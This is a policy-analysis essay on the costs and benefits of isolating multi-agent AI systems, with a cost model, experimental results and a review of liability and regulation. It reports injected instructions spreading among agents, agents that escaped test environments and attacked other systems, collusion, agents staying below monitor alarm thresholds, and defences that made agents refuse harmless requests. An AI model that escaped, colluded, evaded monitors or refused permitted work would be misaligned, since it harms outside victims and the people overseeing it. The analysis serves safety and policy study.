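When a security team cuts a link between two agents, a colleague will eventually ask to restore it. According to premise 4, the team will keep persuading colleagues to leave the link cut as agents become more able. The firm gains from leaving it cut as long as *pL*, the expected yearly loss from hijacks that the link would allow, exceeds *V*, the link's yearly value. Researchers have begun to measure parts of *V*, and the demand for connected agents gives a rough idea of the rest. Neither *pL* nor *V* includes harm to anyone outside the firm.

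### The multi-agent security tax

An operator can protect a group of agents by making each one warier of the others, but the agents may then also refuse reasonable requests from each other. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemical laboratory, where planted instructions could spread among seven agents and cause an explosion. Using five OpenAI models, it ran each pairing of model and defence 36 times and counted the runs that ended without an explosion.

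To measure cooperation, they took 30 agents from runs without an attack, added each defence in turn, and sent the agents harmless but unusual requests. The averages over the five models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist such messages actively | 87.8% | 60.7% |
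| False memory of refusing a malicious request | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning the others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" is the loss of cooperation. The plain warning raised safety by 10.5 points but lowered cooperation by 34.8 points. The later of two GPT-4o versions followed 91.7% of the harmless requests without a defence and 26.1% with the warning. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less cooperative and also caused more explosions. The false memories did not reduce cooperation on average, so the tax depends heavily on the method.

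None of these defences cuts links between agents, so the figures show how much cooperation is lost by making agents suspicious, not by isolating them. They are still relevant to premise 4, because a security team will compare isolation with the alternatives. The best defence in the table did not reduce cooperation, and it works partly by having agents warn one another, which they can do only if they are connected. A firm that believed these results would plant the memories in its agents and keep them connected. But it should be cautious, because the models are old, the attacks were simple, and obeying an odd request is only a rough proxy for working well together, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge.

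### What barriers do to a team's work

How much labelling data increases unfinished tasks and requests for approval depends on the work. Kolluri and colleagues found that their agent Prudentia needed no human approvals on WASP, a benchmark in which no task requires the agent to plan from outside data.

With several agents, the cost also depends on who is linked to whom. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied label creep, in which a restrictive label spreads to everything that its data touches until the rules block harmless work. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data. An agent that handled such data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. Their measure of lost usefulness was

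*L* = tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one / all tool calls.

They compared each arrangement of five working agents with an ideal one, in which any two agents that needed each other's results were directly linked. With four sensitive calls, *L* was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal arrangement when everything went through an orchestrator, about 4 points higher in a hierarchy and about 3 in a ring. It was no higher than in the ideal when every agent could reach every other. Across nine arrangements, *L* tended to be lower when more of the possible links were present (rank correlation −0.96).

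The orchestrator does badly because sensitive results pass through it on their way elsewhere. Its label rises and stays up, and it can then spread that label to agents that never needed the data. The four-agent firm sent all work through its orchestrator to filter messages, but strict labels now give it a reason to restore the direct links it had removed. Direct links also require more monitoring, because *n* fully connected agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

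Gregory and colleagues used no language model and gave the system no way to remove a label, so the effects may not be the same size in real teams. An orchestrator that passes on sealed data without reading it, as multi-CaMeL's does, would probably avoid much of the problem. The firm can also reduce label creep by giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. This lowered *L* in every arrangement and fits the principle of least privilege.

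Isolation can also stop agents from noticing that a job is harmful. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams requests from a malicious user. In a web browser, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks, while a team of an orchestrator and two specialists, also running on GPT-4o, completed 38%. Each specialist received a small instruction, such as filling in a field, and could not see what it was for. The team completed 40 of 42 ordinary tasks and the single agent completed 39, so a firm that tracked only ordinary performance would have missed the rise in harmful completions. The victims of a malicious request are often people outside the firm.

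When all four agents in a team could see the whole task and write to one another, they completed 7% of the harmful tasks and 34 of the ordinary ones. With a shared memory, they completed 8% of the harmful tasks and 41 of the ordinary ones, so connecting them more closely made them more useful with almost no measured loss of safety. But on coding tasks with an orchestrator and four specialists, shared memory lowered ordinary success from 48% to 38% and raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8%. Better safety training shrinks the differences between arrangements. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement.

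### What connected teams gain

The most direct measurements of *V* come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and the same total budget of steps. In one kind of team the agents could not talk to each other, and a program simply joined their answers together. The other three allowed contact through an orchestrator, directly, or both. Results are relative to a single agent:

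| Task | Team without contact | Best connected team | Effect of connecting the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% | about +15% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | about +68% |
| Office work | −11% | +5.6% | about +19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39.1% | about double |

The last column compares teams with and without links between agents, and the links helped a lot. In financial analysis, however, a firm could keep its agents apart and still get about 70% of the gain from using a team, because the agents can read different filings at once and submit their findings separately.

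On planning tasks, a single agent beat every team. To craft one item, it looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Teams also did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent on software engineering. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

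This last result gives premise 4 some support, because *V* may fall for familiar work as models improve. But firms will also give better models harder work. Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, whereas a firm in a hurry may use a team to run more computation at once. The models they tested are also more than a year old. And if one agent does the job as well as four, the firm may merge its email agent with its payments agent. That removes the link through which the two could make a deal, but also the barrier between a stranger's email and the firm's bank account.

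*V* is probably small for a link between agents with unrelated jobs, such as the coding agent and the payments agent, and much larger for a link within a team that shares one job. Premise 4 is therefore most likely to hold for the links that are least useful to firms. Firms will find it hard to keep agents on the same team isolated, and those agents also have the most opportunities for harmful coordination.

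### The market for connection

Developers already sell teams of agents. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to an Anthropic report cited by Kim and colleagues, so customers presumably find the results worth the expense. Lazer and colleagues describe proposals to use connected agents even for security, with one agent for each stage of defending a company's network, from detecting a break-in to recovering from it. In the typical design they show, a coordinator assigns the tasks and the agents share a short-term memory.

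Shared standards make it easier to connect agents. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems such as calendars and customer databases. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a July 2026 version suited to deployments across many servers. Agent2Agent (A2A), the standard for messages between agents, joined the same foundation in August, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The foundation began in December 2025 and by its own count had 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026, including the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership shows interest but is weak evidence of how many agents are actually in contact. A common standard can also help security, because a firm can filter messages more easily when they share the same form.

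In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think these standards may be as important as the agents' own skills. They take seriously the idea that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills, which they call "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and an orchestrator writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, they think such networks could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for them.

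If they are right, *V* could rise steeply with the number of agents a firm can reach, including other firms' agents. Kim and colleagues' results suggest a much less even rise, with large gains on work that is easy to divide and losses on other work.

### Leaky sandboxes and careful agents that lose customers

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade with one another inside a controlled market, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They argue that nobody could seal this market completely, because its economic value comes from what the agents can change in the real world, and any channel that lets them change something could also let something dangerous out. They call this the leakage problem. Their answer is a semi-permeable sandbox, whose operator defines, watches and controls every channel. They add that human approval may fail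 as the last check, because capable agents could produce more requests than people can read, or manipulate the people who read them.

The four-agent firm has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a payments agent that cannot move money is useless. The argument shows that a useful sandbox must leak something, but not how much. An agent that may only pay registered suppliers leaks far less than one with a web browser, and both are useful. Premise 4 is under pressure because relaxing any restriction brings a benefit people can see immediately, while the added danger is a guess.

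Competition adds to this pressure. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, customers may choose one without them. Tomašev and colleagues point to the economist George Akerlof's work on markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose a carefully isolated invoice agent costs €12 an hour to run and a careless one €10. Buyers who could tell them apart would pay €13 for the first and €10.50 for the second. If buyers cannot tell them apart, and half the agents are careless, they will pay no more than the average value of €11.75. The careful seller then loses money and leaves the market, although buyers would have covered its costs if they could have recognised its quality.

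A trustworthy certificate would solve this problem, and Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to command a higher price. Buyers have a reason to pay more because they lose money when their agent is hijacked. If the damage falls on someone else, they have no selfish reason to pay more, even when they can tell which agents are safer.

For that case they suggest Pigouvian taxes, which make whoever causes harm pay its cost, as pollution charges do. In their example, agents from many owners share a database. An agent that fills it with near-copies makes every search slower and less accurate for the rest, so the database charges a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for a new one. They concede that this first requires a way to estimate what information is worth. The estimate would be far harder for harmful coordination between agents, because nobody can tell from a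 message how much harm it will cause.

### A choice between three levels of isolation

A small model with invented numbers shows how far a deployer's interest can differ from everyone else's. The numbers are yearly costs in an arbitrary unit of money, and outside harm is damage to others that the deployer does not pay for.

| | No isolation | Sandbox | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolation | 0 | 2 | 8 |
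| Deployer's expected loss | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| **Deployer's total** | **10** | **5** | **10** |
| Outside harm | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| **Total for everyone** | **40** | **25** | **15** |

The deployer picks the sandbox, which costs it 5, compared with 10 for either alternative. Although the deployer chooses in its own interest, the sandbox also cuts harm to others by a third. Full separation is best overall, but the deployer rejects it because that would mean spending 6 more on isolation to save itself 1.

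Now suppose the firm has to pay a share *s* of the outside harm. The sandbox costs it 5 + 20*s* and full separation 10 + 5*s*. It switches when

5 + 20*s* > 10 + 5*s*, so when *s* > 1/3.

The firm prefers the stricter option once it bears more than a third (5/15) of the outside harm that option prevents. In general, the threshold is the stricter option's extra private cost divided by the outside harm it prevents.

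That threshold moves as technology changes. If the links become more valuable and full separation costs 14 instead of 8, it is still the best choice overall, with a total cost of 21 against 25 for the sandbox, but the firm switches only once it pays more than 11/15, or 73%, of the harm. If engineers bring the cost of full separation below 3, the firm chooses it without any liability. Research that makes full separation cheaper can therefore achieve the same result as a law. If the cost rises above 18, the sandbox becomes the better choice overall, and a regulator would be wrong to require full separation.

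The model assumes that somebody knows these numbers. Firms have some idea of what isolation costs them and what a theft would cost, but nobody has a good estimate of the harm to others from agents acting together, or of how much of that harm each kind of isolation prevents.

### Who might make deployers pay

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its test agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The victim was another company, so this is a clear case of outside harm. If the state wins, any firm whose agents could break into someone else's systems will have to expect a larger *s*. The suit is less than a month old, and a settlement might leave foreseeability undecided.

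The US Federal Trade Commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company is probably most exposed to such a case if it promised customers more safety than it delivered. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, so the inquiry may affect behaviour even without a ruling.

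The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly this month, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters. Both had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) explains that the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling is €60 million, regardless of the damage its agents did. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

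All three cases concern two large developers. The firm with four agents is a deployer that bought its models from someone else, so none of the cases directly raises the share it has to pay. They could raise it indirectly if developers respond by changing their products or requiring isolation in their contracts.

Ordinary liability law reaches deployers better, but it works only when victims can trace the damage. If they identify the responsible firm in one case out of five and courts then award exactly the damage done, *s* is 20%, and the firm in the model keeps its sandbox. Courts would have to award more than 1.67 times the damage for the firm to give it up. Shared liability also weakens the incentive. Suppose four firms' agents cause a loss that any one firm could have prevented by separating its own agents. If a court divides the damages equally, each firm expects to pay a quarter, which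 is below the threshold, so none of them separates its agents.

Tomašev and colleagues think the law can handle shared responsibility, because it already treats a corporation as one legal person instead of sorting out which employee did what. They suggest something similar for groups of agents. That seems workable when the agents have one owner, but the two payments agents that together ruined a supplier belonged to unrelated firms, and each had taken no longer to pay than its contract allowed.

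Insurance can strengthen liability but can't replace it, because an insurer has no reason to price harm that its customer will never have to pay for. With *s* at 50%, the firm in the model would expect to owe 10 a year with a sandbox and 2.5 with full separation. An insurer that checked firms' systems could offer a discount of 7.5 for separating, which is more than the 5 it would cost the firm. Charging every firm the same premium would remove the incentive completely. Insurers can also refuse to cover agents that lack certain controls, which acts as a private entry rule wherever the firms' own customers demand proof of cover.

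Courts and insurers can check a firm's conduct against a standard. A firm that ignored a widely used one would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Large buyers can act faster than courts. If a government or a bank refuses to buy from suppliers whose agents can freely contact one another, suppliers have to comply or lose the contract. But most buyers will ask for measures that protect themselves rather than others. Governments are the most likely exception, because the people harmed may be their own citizens.

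### The case for mandates and the case against

Supporters of a legal duty to isolate agents can argue that lawsuits cannot recover more than a firm owns. Suppose the outside harm of 20 in the sandbox column is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster costing 1,000, and the firm's assets are worth 100. The firm would pay 100 and go bankrupt, so its expected bill is only 2 a year. In effect, *s* cannot exceed 10%, however strict the courts are. A duty to isolate agents applies before any disaster, so it does not depend on whether the firm could pay for one.

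A rule also protects careful firms from being undercut, because a careless seller loses its €2 advantage when every seller has to pay for isolation. Some harm never leads to a lawsuit. Customers who pay slightly too much because pricing agents have settled on high prices may never find out, and each has lost too little to sue.

Opponents can reply that regulators don't know which design to require. In Hagag and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, an orchestrated team of four specialists completed 31% of harmful browser tasks, compared with 16% for a chain of agents and 7% for a fully connected group. On harmful coding tasks, the orchestrated team completed 17.5%, the chain 42.5% and the fully connected group 20.6%. A law requiring one design would have been wrong for one of the two kinds of task, and with a better-trained model the choice of design might have made little difference.

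Another objection to a general duty to isolate agents is its cost. If most firms' agents would never collude, all firms would pay for a danger that few of them create, and small firms would find it hardest to afford the engineers and auditors. Strict rules may also drive staff to unapproved agents, which OpenAI's guide for business customers warns about. Many products already have a security certificate but no documented sandbox, and a legal duty could easily produce more such certificates.

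These objections apply mostly to rules that prescribe an architecture, and much less to duties to keep logs that agents can't edit, link each agent to a legally responsible owner, or report serious incidents. Such duties cost little compared with full separation, remain useful whichever design turns out to be safest, and raise *s* by making harm easier to trace. There is a reasonable case for also requiring separation for agents that can move large sums or reach critical systems, where one failure could cause losses greater than the deployer's assets, but the evidence does not yet support requiring it of every deployer.

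### Safeguards that security budgets are least likely to fund

A firm's security team buys protection for the firm. Several of the measures that Tomašev and colleagues propose, along with others that follow from the experiments on collusion, protect mainly other people or work only if many firms adopt them:

- Barriers between different firms' agents. A firm will filter what a supplier's agent sends, because the message might hijack its own. It has no such reason to keep its pricing agent from adjusting to a rival's. Tomašev and colleagues would divide agent markets into compartments, so that an agent which runs code could reach one that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway.
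- Monitoring of the whole network. The monitor would track which agents deal with one another and look for stable clusters or sudden jumps in what a group can do. One firm sees only its own corner. The exact alarm thresholds would have to stay secret and change over time, because agents might learn to stay just below them.
- Circuit breakers that slow or stop many firms' agents together when activity rises abnormally fast. A firm that paused alone would lose business to those that carried on.
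- Variety among the models that competing firms use. The supplier that failed when two similar agents held back payment needed its customers to differ from each other, and neither customer could arrange that by itself.
- Joint tests of agents with different owners. Each firm can test its own agents, but nobody owns the group they form when they meet.
- Prompt sharing of incident reports. The firm that reports a failure bears the embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to firms that can now avoid the same mistake.

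Industry bodies, insurers or governments could pay for these measures. Some of the measures need a central operator that can observe and halt many firms' agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such an operator would itself be a target. A company, or conceivably a group of agents, that gained control of it could switch off the safeguards or turn them against competitors. They say that whoever runs it must remain accountable and incorruptible, but leave open how to ensure this.
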